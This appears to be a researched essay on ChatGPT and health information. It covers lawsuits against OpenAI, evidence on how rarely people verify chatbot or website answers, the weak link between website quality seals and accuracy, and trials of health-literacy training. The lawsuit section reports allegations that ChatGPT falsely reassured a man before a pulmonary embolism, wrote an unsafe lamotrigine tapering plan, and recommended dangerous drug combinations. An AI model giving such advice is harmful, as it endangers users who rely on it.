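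Terms of use can make certain uses a breach by the customer. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI had previously barred users from giving other people medical advice through ChatGPT, and in October 2025 it also barred them from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, denied at the time that this was a new restriction and said the model's behaviour hadn't changed. If Singhal is right, ChatGPT kept answering these questions even though the terms barred this use.

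Under the California product liability rules that the lawsuits invoke, a product must be reasonably safe in any use its maker could foresee, even an unintended one. OpenAI has announced how many people ask ChatGPT about health, so it can hardly call that use unforeseeable. Under the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, warnings are also no substitute for a reasonably safe design, a principle close to the hierarchy of controls. A German court has held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, treating them as Google's own words.

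### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Winters had used the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT since 2024 and uploaded scans and lab results to it. He alleges that early replies told him to consult a healthcare provider, but that this advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer. He also alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had eight to ten more.

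He says that on 13 July 2025 he told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it called this "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

Winters argues that OpenAI designed the product badly and failed to warn him. To support the design claim, he points out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so OpenAI knows how to stop a conversation. This shows that refusals are possible, but a request for lyrics is much easier to recognise than a falsely reassuring answer about groin pain.

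His claim about warnings fits poorly with his own account. His lawyers argue that a proper warning would have helped by "introducing necessary skepticism". But he had been advised to see a professional, his family had urged him to get care, and his wife is a registered nurse. He was also sceptical enough to ask ChatGPT repeatedly, by his account, whether it was certain that he didn't need a doctor. A stronger warning might not have stopped him from relying on the source he doubted, so the design claim is more persuasive.

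Winters's third claim is that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. He relies partly on a California law against AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional. The law took effect in January 2026, about six months after his embolism, so he may have trouble applying it to what ChatGPT told him in 2025.

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that Winters also wants ChatGPT Health halted. A family had brought similar claims two months before his case, over a teenager's fatal overdose, although the article repeats a description of his case as the first of its kind. The family alleges that ChatGPT recommended doses and increasingly dangerous combinations of drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

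Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication. The Straits Times reports that the drug was lamotrigine and that the plan, which doctors called unsafe, reduced the dose from 400 mg towards zero. Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Nearly every checklist tells users not to use AI to change their medication. But she was lonely, had lost her job and relied on ChatGPT for many other decisions, so a checklist might not have stopped her. If ChatGPT had refused to write the schedule, that safeguard would not have depended on her remembering a checklist.

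The Iowa attorney general's suit, also from October, is only partly about health. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) describes it as a consumer protection case, mainly about children, over missing warnings and restrictions. The alleged harms include false medical advice and the encouragement of violence and self-harm.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered the Florida suit by saying that ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a healthcare provider, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). After the teenager's overdose, he called the situation "heartbreaking" and said that "ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*. OpenAI also said that the teenager had used an earlier version that is no longer available. Pusateri's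 reply to the Florida suit is about what OpenAI intended, which matters a great deal to a device regulator but less to a court that asks what OpenAI could foresee.

### Slow rules, lost answers and missing facts

The main objection to relying on developers and regulators is that their safeguards come late, block good advice along with bad, and can't account for what a user leaves out.

Forcing a developer to act does take time. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, told reporters that Congress had more than 150 AI bills before it and that most had not had a committee vote, so he thought it "foolish" to wait. Lawsuits are also slow. Winters sued a year after his embolism, and a ruling on GPT-4o could arrive long after OpenAI has moved everyone to other models, though it could still set a standard for those models. Tanatarova reports that a draft bill in Utah would settle in advance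 whether developers, doctors or healthcare organisations are responsible when AI errors harm patients. Developers don't have to wait for laws or rulings, and they can change a model for all its users much faster than a health service can teach those users.

Errors in a safeguard that applies to everyone can affect everyone. If a filter wrongly withheld a good answer from one in 200 of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, more than a million would lose it, including some with nobody else to ask. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, which also describes serious risks, reports that some people see chatbots as a "better than nothing" source of mental health support, especially out of hours. David Chandler, who has psoriasis and runs a charity for people with the condition, warns in *BBC*, a post on a health information forum, that an "overheated narrative" could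 stifle the benefits. He compares AI to satellite navigation, which is useful as long as the driver still watches the road.

Altman has defended a more permissive position, arguing in a Politico interview cited by Opsahl that some harm is acceptable in exchange for what AI offers and for people's agency. That view is defensible for risks that people knowingly take, but less convincing for someone who believes a false reassurance, because they don't know they are taking a risk.

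Developers have to choose where to be strict. A chatbot that refused every question about medication would fail people who only want to know whether to take a tablet with food. One that explained the drug but declined to plan a withdrawal without the prescriber's involvement would refuse far fewer questions. Developers would need to measure false alarms as well as missed dangers, as checklist writers should.

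The hardest problem for developers and regulators to solve is that users leave out facts. As Tanatarova notes, a chatbot doesn't know what a "bad headache" means for the person typing it, and participants in the Oxford study that Flashman cites often left out important details. A developer can have the chatbot ask when the headache began and whether the person has a stiff neck, as a nurse would on the phone, but can't make people answer or mention a symptom they don't think is relevant. But omissions don't explain every case. If Winters's account is accurate, he told ChatGPT about the dizzy spells, the weeks in a recliner and the pain in his groin.

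## Whether people check when nobody asks them to

Supporters of checklists assume that people will run the checks, and critics doubt it. Most people say in surveys that they check, which supports the first view, but studies in which researchers watch people search or record what they click support the critics. The same disagreement existed around 2002, when the advice to check was about websites.

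### Searching for health advice in Heidelberg

*How do consumers search for and appraise health information* (Eysenbach and Köhler, 2002) compared how people in Heidelberg, Germany, said they judged health websites with what they did. In March 2001 the researchers held three focus groups with 21 people who had looked up health information online before. They said they mainly looked for the source, a professional design, a scientific or official look, clear language and ease of use. Some wanted to see the owner's credentials, a recent update or the approval of a health authority. The participants came up with much of the JAMA list by themselves and added a few signs of their own, such as a photo of an honestly smiling owner.

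That September the researchers watched 17 people search, six of whom had been in the focus groups. Each person got eight or nine questions that real patients had asked, such as whether a traveller to Australia needs malaria tablets. They had up to 20 minutes per question, and the researchers told them to search as they would at home and to think aloud. Software logged the web addresses they visited, and a camera filmed them and the screen.

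None of the 17 looked up who ran a site, opened an "about us" page, a disclaimer or a disclosure statement, or clicked the Health on the Net logo, a quality seal that some of the sites carried. Half of their site visits lasted 37 seconds or less. When people kept searching after finding an answer, it was generally because they didn't understand the answer, not because they distrusted the source.

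Straight after the searches, the researchers asked 12 of the participants where each of their answers had come from. They correctly named the site or the organisation behind it for 18 of 86 answers, and knew its type of owner, such as a government agency or a company, for 20. The sites had disclosed this information every time. In six cases, people looking up the law on abortion ended up on an Austrian or Swiss site, whose advice might not apply in Germany, and only half noticed.

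The sample was small and nobody's health depended on the answers, so people may have checked less than they would at home. But they were volunteers who knew someone was watching, and three were nurses, which should have encouraged checking. Participants who forgot a source may still have considered it, since someone can glance at a logo, decide to trust it and forget the name. The lack of visits to "about us" pages is harder to explain. The participants did find answers to 129 of the 136 questions, and the researchers noticed no gross misinformation, so the lack of checking may have done them little harm.

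*Vital Decisions*, a 2002 Pew Internet report by Fox and Rainie, describes an American telephone survey from the same summer of 500 people who looked for health information online. Experts at the time recommended checking a site's sponsor and the date of its information. About a quarter of the respondents said they always checked the source, date and privacy policy, another quarter said they did so "most of the time", and half said they did so only sometimes, hardly ever or never.

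Even a quarter looks too high. Pew Internet also reported that only about one in five had ever checked a site's privacy policy, which is fewer than the share who supposedly always did. The groupings may have combined answers to separate questions, or some people may have exaggerated. If a quarter of people really looked up the source every time, the chance of finding none among 17 would be less than 1% (0.75^17 ≈ 0.0075). Americans surveyed by telephone and Germans in a laboratory are different groups, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

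### What chatbot users report

Nine in ten Americans who use AI for medical information say they check it, according to Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026). The Harris Poll ran the survey online from 26 February to 2 March with 2,057 adults, of whom 1,285 used AI for medical information. In the published wording, 90% of these users say they "take steps to check the legitimacy" of what AI tells them. The steps they named most often were:

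- talking to a healthcare professional (41%)
- comparing the answer with other reputable AI or online platforms (39%)
- checking the sources in the answer (37%)
- using academic and medical databases (32%)

The 90% combines all kinds of steps, and no single step reached half. Merck Manuals gave no figure for how often people took them. A woman who once asked her doctor about a ChatGPT answer, then acted on the next thirty without checking, could truthfully say that she takes steps. People also tend to give pollsters the responsible answer, and they may not remember their checks accurately. The trade publication TechTarget presented these self-reports as actual behavior in its headline, *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources*.

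The sponsor, Merck Manuals, has an interest in the result. It publishes medical reference works, has its own AI search tool, and describes its mission as providing resources that people can use to make sure AI results are correct. That isn't a reason to think the numbers are false, and Merck's 41% for talking to a professional even looks modest next to the 58% who told KFF the same week that they had followed up on a physical health question. But people who follow up aren't always checking the AI's answer. Of the people KFF polled about their use of AI for health, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, and some of them would have gone anyway and never mentioned the chatbot.

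Surveys find less checking when they ask how often people do it. In May, KFF asked people who get health information from social media how often they verify it. Only 36% said they followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time, 35% consulted another online source that often, and 21% checked a health agency's website. KFF didn't ask AI users this question, but 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them. People that confident may see little need to check.

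Surveys of general chatbot use give very different figures for how many people always check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what they received, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 14 people said they always verified and 39 never did, out of about 1,000 respondents (a total inferred from the reported percentages). The gap is probably due to participants understanding "always" and "verify" differently, rather than to such a large difference in habits.

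### What people do with cited links

Direct evidence on checking is scarce. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to chatbots that a company, hospital or university offers as its own. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision), which researchers often conflate. A patient can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it without checking it.

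Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, nearly all examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. We therefore can't tell from most research on over-reliance whether people checked and missed the error or never checked. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether people scrutinise AI advisers less than ordinary search engines.

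The largest record of clicks covers Google's AI summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source link inside the summary 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. Summaries may appear more often for questions with a short answer, which could explain some of that difference.

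People click references somewhat more when told to judge accuracy, but still rarely. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had 12 undergraduates put general-knowledge questions to nine chatbots and evaluate the answers. The researchers didn't mention the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were less accurate. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots reliably, but even ChatGPT's rates were low for people whose only task was to judge whether the answers were right.

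Counting clicks on cited links leaves out any checking that people do elsewhere, and there may be a lot of it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer on the screen, and half the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a web search button or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited came from the chatbot's links.

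Some participants checked every answer and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. People are therefore unlikely to save their checking for doubtful answers without being prompted. A checklist also has to reach the people who never check, who are probably the least likely to look for one.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. Where the answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it, 28.7% of users questioned or disputed it. That is far above the click rates, but it includes much weaker forms of checking. "Are you sure?" counts, although it only sends the user back to the system that may have made the mistake. The figure also leaves out everyone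 who read an answer and closed the window, and transcripts can't show whether someone who moved on to another question had looked up the answer first.

Almost none of this evidence is about health. Yazan and colleagues cite one exception, a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, in which people who answered medical questions with AI checked other sources less than people without it and got fewer answers right. The experiment relied on participants' own reports of what they had consulted. People with a frightening symptom may well check more than students asking why leaves change colour. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said that the greater the impact of a wrong answer, the more likely they were to verify it.

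Researchers also count checks per answer or per search, but harm comes from answers that people act on. Someone who asks 50 questions out of curiosity, acts on one and checks that one has a checking rate of 2%, despite doing everything a sensible checklist would require. People may therefore do more useful checking than a 1% click rate suggests. That rate is still incompatible with the Merck survey's headline figure if readers take the figure to mean that people check most of what they are told.

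### Why people skip the check

Checking takes time, and many people use a chatbot to save time. KFF found that 65% of people who had used AI for health said wanting quick information or support was a major reason, and speed was also the most common reason in the Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues. There is also a lot to check. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

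Chatbots often leave the hardest part of checking, finding the sources, to the user. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, about 32% of answers that users engaged with invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The conversations end in 2025, and some platforms kept their sources in a separate field, so current chatbots may do better.

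A fluent answer also feels finished. Right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and well organised, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, so the writing gives readers no reason to pause and check. The researchers add that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. One participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) explained not verifying by saying, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Search results make people choose between pages, whereas a summary gives them a natural place to stop. The Decoder reported that in the Pew browsing data, 26% of people ended their session after a page with an AI summary, compared with 16% after an ordinary results page.

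Many people check an answer only when something looks wrong. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one participant said in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. This approach works for absurd answers but fails when a wrong answer is plausible or the reader doesn't know enough medicine to find it strange.

Of the reasons people don't check, the hardest to overcome is that most answers are right. A check is worth making when the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check exposes the error, times the harm avoided, outweighs the time and effort of checking. Suppose that 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and that a five-minute check catches three in five of the errors. Someone who checks all 100 answers spends more than eight hours and catches three errors, which is 2 hours 47 minutes per error. If only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, each error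 caught takes almost 14 hours. That isn't worthwhile for questions about vitamin C, but a five-minute check is worth making at either error rate for a question about stopping an epilepsy drug, because a wrong answer could do so much harm.

People learn from experience to check even less than this calculation would justify, because a user who doesn't check rarely finds out that an answer was wrong. In 2001, 69% of the people Fox and Rainie surveyed said they had never seen wrong or misleading health information online, and 72% thought you could believe all or most of the health information there. Today 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. Much of that satisfaction is probably deserved, but someone a chatbot had wrongly reassured would also call the information helpful until their symptoms got worse.

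These reasons make low rates of checking unsurprising, but they don't settle whether a checklist would raise those rates, because none of the people in these studies had just read one. Studies that tried to prompt checking are separate evidence. This section covers how often people check without a prompt, which is the rate any prompt has to improve on.

### How to measure real checking

A good measure would record behaviour as it happens, including searches in another tab, questions to a second chatbot and phone calls to a pharmacist, as well as clicks on cited links. It would also record whether people checked before they acted, since looking up a drug after taking it is too late. And it would count checks separately for the answers that people acted on.

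It should also separate trying to check from succeeding, as Blanchard and colleagues recommend. Opening a second page is an attempt, and it succeeds if the person can then tell whether the first answer was right. To measure that, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. In Pew Internet's old survey, 87% of people who had found similar information on several sites said the agreement made them more confident, but only 23% of those who had found different information said it made them less confident. Comparing sites is a weak check if it usually reassures people and seldom makes them doubt. The report also warned that several sites might carry the same syndicated article, so their agreement might mean nothing.

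Yazan and colleagues come closest to measuring unprompted checking, because they logged the pages participants visited across the browser and knew which answers were wrong. But their questions weren't about health, and participants earned 10 pence for each right answer and had installed the tracker themselves. Half the answers were also wrong, which is probably far more than most people meet in daily use and makes checking more useful than usual. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* records clicks and searches as well as what participants said they had relied on, so researchers can compare the two.

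A better study would recruit people who already ask chatbots about their health and, with their consent, log their chats and browsing for several months. Clinicians could grade the answers afterwards, so researchers wouldn't have to plant errors in real medical advice. The logs would miss things like a call to a pharmacist, so researchers would also have to ask participants how they checked a particular answer. They would need to ask within a day or two, because people remember a recent phone call better than they can describe their habits.

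## Whether the signs on a checklist track accuracy

Most readers can't judge whether medical content is accurate, so checklists have them look for signs of quality instead. If inaccurate pages carry these signs as often as accurate ones, a reader can run every check and still believe something false. In the 2000s, several groups of researchers tested how well the signs track accuracy on health websites. They compared the content of pages with guidelines or expert opinion and looked at whether the accurate pages carried more of the signs.

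### Signs compared with expert judgement

*Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet* (Fallis and Frické, 2002) compared pages on treating a child's fever at home with a list of points drawn from authoritative sources. *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites* (Kunst, Groot and colleagues, 2002) compared sites on five topics, including sprained ankles and emergency contraception, with published guidelines. *Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective...* (Bernstam, Walji and colleagues, 2008) had two clinicians independently look for false statements on pages found through ordinary searches.

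| Study | Sample | Signs tested | Pages judged inaccurate | Signs that went with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallis and Frické | 100 pages on fever in children | Signs from published guides, including author, credentials, date, advertising, copyright notice, type of domain and the HONcode seal | No share given; pages sorted into "more accurate" and "less accurate" | HONcode seal, an organisation's domain, copyright notice |
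| Kunst and colleagues | 121 sites on five topics | Source, date, strength of the evidence | 50 (41%) covered less than a third of the guideline points | All three, but weakly |
| Bernstam and colleagues | 343 pages on breast cancer | 15 criteria, including credentials, references and editorial review, plus domain, search engine and whether the link was an advertisement | 18 (5.2%) had at least one false statement | None reliably |

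The share of bad pages varies so much partly because the researchers measured different faults. Kunst and colleagues measured coverage, so a site could be rated in the lowest band for leaving things out, even if everything on it was true. Bernstam and colleagues counted false statements, so a page could pass even if it left out half of what a patient needed. Omissions can do harm, as false statements can. For example, a page on emergency contraception that never mentions the time limit may contain no error, but a woman who relies on it may act too late.

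The fever study is the most encouraging for checklist writers, but the three signs that were associated with accuracy aren't the ones most guides stress. Pages with a named author or medical credentials were not more accurate, and pages with advertising or no recent date were not less accurate. The copyright notice was the least useful of the three signs, and people selling fever cures would soon add one to their pages if guides told readers to look for it.

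The breast cancer study also tested the domain, on more than three times as many pages, but it did not reliably identify the inaccurate ones. Only 18 pages were inaccurate, though, so the researchers could have missed a moderately useful sign. Pages that met more of the criteria had errors slightly less often, and the link was probably not due to chance (p = 0.018). But it was far too weak to help a reader, because the number of criteria met accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in whether a page contained an error (r = −0.128).

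Topic was a much better guide to accuracy, as the odds of an error were 15.6 times as high on pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine. Five of those 15 pages were inaccurate, according to the count that the surgeon David Gorski quotes in Respectful Insolence's *Breast cancer information on the Internet* (2008). Someone who skipped all 15 would have avoided five of the 18 inaccurate pages and missed ten accurate ones. Of the 328 pages left, 13 would still have contained an error, which is 4.0%, compared with 5.2% of all the pages. Gorski thinks the study underestimated the problem because the reviewers counted errors about breast cancer but not about the alternative treatments. He also complains that the pages dated from 2004.

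Accuracy may also depend on who publishes a site. *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, a review of studies from the first year of the pandemic, includes six that checked websites for accuracy. Four found inaccurate statements on between 28% and 58% of sites, and two found them on fewer than 10%. Government and healthcare sites tended to do well and pages by independent users badly, while news sites did well in one study and badly in another. Readers can use this pattern when a site names its owner, but they still have to know which owners to trust.

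### Signs that nearly every page carries

Some signs were too common on these pages to help readers much. Of the 121 sites that Kunst and colleagues assessed, 113 gave the source of their information and eight didn't. Fifty sites were in the lowest band for accuracy. Even if all eight sites without a source were among those 50, a reader who rejected them would still have accepted the other 42 poor ones. At best, then, checking for a source would have lowered the chance that a site was poor from 41% (50 in 121) to 37% (42 in 113).

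A rare sign has the opposite fault of ruling out good sites. Only 22 of the 121 sites stated how strong their evidence was. A reader who insisted on this would have rejected the other 99, including at least 49 of the 71 better sites.

Dates could have been a more useful sign. Fifty-nine sites gave one, and if all of those had been better sites, a reader who rejected every undated site would have rejected all 50 poor sites and only 12 better ones. But some poor sites also gave dates. To separate better sites from poor ones, a sign has to be about as common as good information and appear on the pages that contain it.

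Like the Brief DISCERN cut-off, even a strong sign of inaccuracy would have ruled out mostly sound pages on breast cancer, because only 18 of the 343 pages were inaccurate. Suppose half of those 18 had lacked references, compared with one in ten of the other 325. That would be a much stronger sign than any the researchers found. A reader who rejected pages without references would have avoided nine inaccurate pages but lost about 32 accurate ones.

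Users who trust only sites with every sign of credibility may reject every site they find. No site in *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* met all the credibility criteria, and the average score was 7.45 out of 13. But none contradicted any point on the researchers' accuracy checklist. Wikipedia scored highest for accuracy, although its articles don't have a named author with credentials. The sites' main fault was leaving out information. Only eight fully covered one of the two points on drug safety, and only seven fully covered the other.

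### Ratings that few people had tested

If single signs are weak, a carefully designed rating that combines them might track accuracy better. Gagliardi and Jadad (2002), in *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information*, looked for evidence that anyone had built such a rating. The 98 instruments they had counted by 2001 were awards and seals that websites displayed, unlike DISCERN, which is a questionnaire for readers. To validate an instrument, its makers would have to show that it measures what they claim and that different raters give the same site the same score.

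Of the 47 instruments in the first review, 14 came with a description of how they were developed and five with instructions for use. None had results for either test. Of the 51 newer instruments, 11 came from organisations whose websites had disappeared and 35 from organisations that didn't reveal their criteria. The remaining five had published criteria but no sign of validation. A patient could therefore see an award given for undisclosed reasons by an organisation that no longer existed. Healthfinder, a US government health site, featured many of these awards.

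The two researchers had already questioned in 1998 whether such instruments "lead to more good than harm", according to California Healthline's *HEALTH INFORMATION*. Greenberg, D'Andrea and Lorence (2003) wrote *Setting the Public Agenda For Online Health Search* for URAC, which accredited health websites and had its own seal. They found no clear evidence to favour one set of criteria over another, and called for research on whether sites with seals have better content.

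DISCERN had a firmer basis, because its developers did test whether raters agreed. For the founding paper on *DISCERN*, 15 people who provided health information for a living and 13 members of self-help groups scored leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations. The developers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the overall rating it was:

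- 0.53 among the expert panel that had helped to design the instrument
- 0.40 among the information providers
- 0.23 among the self-help group members

Practised raters can agree more closely. Rees, Ford and Sheard (2002) reported a kappa of 0.65 between two raters who scored 31 leaflets on prostate cancer. But the intended users of a user-side checklist are most like the self-help group members, and many patients probably know less than someone who has joined a national organisation for their condition. DISCERN's developers found more agreement among people who had experience with the tool or professional knowledge, and they recommended training.

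Low agreement between raters limits how well their scores can track accuracy. As a rough guide, if kappa measures a score's reliability, the correlation between one person's ratings and accuracy can't exceed the square root of kappa. That limit is about 0.48 for the self-help group members and about 0.73 for the expert panel. The real correlation could be much lower, since two people can agree about a leaflet and both fail to notice that it is wrong.

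### The HONcode seal

The HONcode seal spared readers the scoring. The Health On the Net Foundation (HON), based in Geneva, checked a site on the public's behalf, and the reader only had to look for a logo. It was the most successful scheme of its kind, with more than 7,400 certified sites in 102 countries by the end of 2010. Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler (2011), in *Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience*, summarise its eight principles:

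- authority: give the authors' qualifications
- complementarity: support the relationship between doctor and patient, and don't replace it
- privacy: keep visitors' personal data confidential
- attribution: cite sources and give dates
- justifiability: back up claims about benefits and performance
- transparency: present information accessibly and give a working email contact
- financial disclosure: say who funds the site
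- advertising policy: keep advertisements separate from editorial content

Site owners applied for the seal voluntarily. HON's reviewers went through each site, told the owner which principles it failed to meet and issued the seal once the owner had made the changes. The seal lasted a year, after which HON reviewed the site again. HON kept the logo on its own server and linked it to a certificate there to make the seal harder to copy. Readers who thought a certified site was breaking the rules could complain through the certificate, and HON aimed to deal with complaints within two weeks.

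The rule about justifying claims came closest to testing accuracy. A page's owner could satisfy most of the other rules by adding a biography, a funding statement and a contact address, without correcting errors in the medical advice, such as a wrong dose of paracetamol for a toddler.

In December 2007, France's national health authority chose HON to certify French health websites free of charge under a 2004 law, according to Digital Health's *Health on Net chosen for French websites* (2007). HON and the authority later found that 89% of certified sites met all eight principles six to eight months after certification, compared with 0.6% of French health sites that had never applied. This is good evidence that certification made sites more open, but the study measured only compliance with the code, not accuracy. A missing seal meant little, since the 0.6% figure shows that almost no ordinary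 site would have qualified without help. Many reputable sites, including some run by the NHS, weren't registered.

In the fever study, the HON seal was one of the three signs associated with accuracy, perhaps because careful organisations were more likely to apply for it. If so, readers could learn something useful from the seal about the organisation behind a page, even though HON hadn't checked the medical content.

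In *Amendement N° 273* (Assemblée nationale, 2011), the French government proposed removing a certification requirement for companies' websites from a drug safety bill. One reason it gave was that the certification behind the HONcode seal did not concern a site's content. Health On the Net's own advice to patients was easier to misread. It told them that many sites "display confidence and reliability through the HONcode seal", then listed what the certificate covered, such as openness about authors, funding and advertising. A patient who read only the first part could reasonably have taken the seal to mean that a site's advice was right.

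The scheme ended because the money ran out. Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, a retired director at the World Health Organization, recalled that Célia Boyer of HON had warned him more than a year earlier that a lack of funding might close it. Reviewing 7,400 sites a year means about 30 every working day, a heavy load for a small foundation that issued certificates for free. The Australasian Menopause Society's *HON Affiliation* dates the announcement of the closure to September 2022. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023) quotes the notice on HON's website, which gave 15 December 2022 as the closing date. The menopause society, which had held the seal for 17 years, still offers its last certificate for download and says it still follows the principles, but HON can no longer check whether it does.

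British patients can also look for the PIF TICK, which RCS England's *Reliability of information* recommends as a sign that information is evidence-based, up to date and easy to understand. Calling information evidence-based is a stronger claim than HON makes. Researchers could test it as the fever study did, by comparing pages that carry the mark with similar pages that don't, using clinicians who can't see which is which.

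### What transparency can do for a reader

These tools were not designed to detect falsehood, which is a good answer to much of this criticism. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) states that DISCERN can't assess the accuracy of the evidence behind a publication, because that would mean checking it against other sources. The instrument was for people working alone, without specialist knowledge or a second publication. Such readers can see whether a leaflet gives its sources and mentions risks, but not whether what it says about them is true.

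This defence works for DISCERN as a guide to choosing or writing leaflets. Patients making a decision about treatment need to know their options, the uncertainties and what would happen without treatment, so a leaflet that leaves these out is inadequate even if it contains no errors. But the handbook also says that DISCERN can assess the most common causes of inaccurate information, such as old evidence, bias and claims that a reader can't check. The website studies give little support to this prediction about accuracy. In the fever study, pages without a recent date were not noticeably less accurate.

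Readers also have difficulty judging from a single page whether its information is complete. Anyone can see that a page on statins has no section on side effects, but if that section leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug, only readers who already know about the interaction will notice. Bernstam and colleagues, in a passage that Gorski quotes, warned that the internet "may tell the truth but not the whole truth". They thought readers could easily find a survival rate for early breast cancer, but would struggle to work out who should and shouldn't take the drug trastuzumab, because the answer was scattered across many pages.

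Some patient advocates kept recommending the old signs anyway. In response to the 2008 study, *Quality of Breast Cancer Information*, from the women's health organisation Our Bodies Ourselves, advised readers to give most weight to financial interests, authorship, sources and dates. It told them to be sceptical of information that failed on these points and didn't come from a source they trusted. The second condition makes this more sensible than relying on the signs alone, because readers needn't reject an undated page from a hospital they trust. But it also makes the advice depend mostly on readers already knowing whom to trust.

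With safety advice, the main danger is that a checklist will reassure readers about a harmful page because it gives an author, sources and a date. *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web* cites an earlier study's example of a popular site with an article about bathing in cool water and taking health supplements immediately after a stroke. Adding an author's name, references and a recent date would not make that advice safer, but it might make a frightened reader more willing to follow it. A checklist can also wrongly flag sound advice about a stroke because the page has no date or named author.

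Readers can still use references to check a claim against its source, though this takes more time than counting them. Bernstam's team hoped that the criteria might eventually be used in an automated tool to screen out misinformation. Until then, as Medical Xpress' *Review of online breast cancer information encourages healthy skepticism for consumers* (2008) reported, the team advised patients to be sceptical, make sure that what they read applied to their own case, and see a clinician before acting on it. Patients can follow this advice without checking for a logo, a date or an author's name.

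## Whether training improved how people judge health information

Readers taught to weigh the signs on a page may get more out of them than untrained readers. People can also learn to judge a health claim without relying on how the page looks. Researchers have tested both kinds of teaching since the early 2000s, mostly on websites and health claims, while lessons about AI are a separate and newer subject. Some of the largest gains came from a term of lessons in Ugandan primary schools. A Norwegian trial came close to simply handing parents a checklist, and those who used it judged an article no better than those who didn't.

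### Two studies, then seven, then twelve

There have been very few trials of this kind of training for the public. Car, Lang and colleagues (2011), in *Interventions for enhancing consumers' online health literacy*, looked for controlled studies from 1990 to March 2008 of teaching people to find, judge or use health information online. They found only two. One was a trial of a course for people with HIV, with 448 participants. The other study, of classes for healthy adults over 50, had 22. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to guide the design of such teaching.

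Lee, Hoti and colleagues (2014), in *Interventions to Assist Health Consumers to Find Reliable Online Health Information*, accepted a wider range of studies and found seven publications. Two were randomised trials and the other five had no control group. In most of them, participants assessed their own progress. In rural Maine, for example, teachers gave students five one-hour lessons on health information, and the share who felt confident about evaluating what they found online rose from 18% to 48%. The researchers did not objectively measure whether the students had become better at it.

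By 2024 the number of studies had reached twelve. *An integrative systematic review on interventions to improve layperson's ability to identify...* (Mohamed, Kittle and colleagues, 2024) included seven randomised trials and rated them all as moderate in quality. None of the trials reported whether the people assessing the results knew who had received the training.

Only two studies got the top rating. One tested an educational video for people with HIV, which made no significant difference to how well they looked after themselves. The other evaluated a two-hour Australian workshop by asking participants how much they thought their knowledge and skills had improved. Lee and colleagues had already criticised the workshop study for having no control group. It could still get the top rating because the rating tool has different standards for each study design. A well-conducted questionnaire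 study can therefore score higher than a randomised trial with incomplete reporting.

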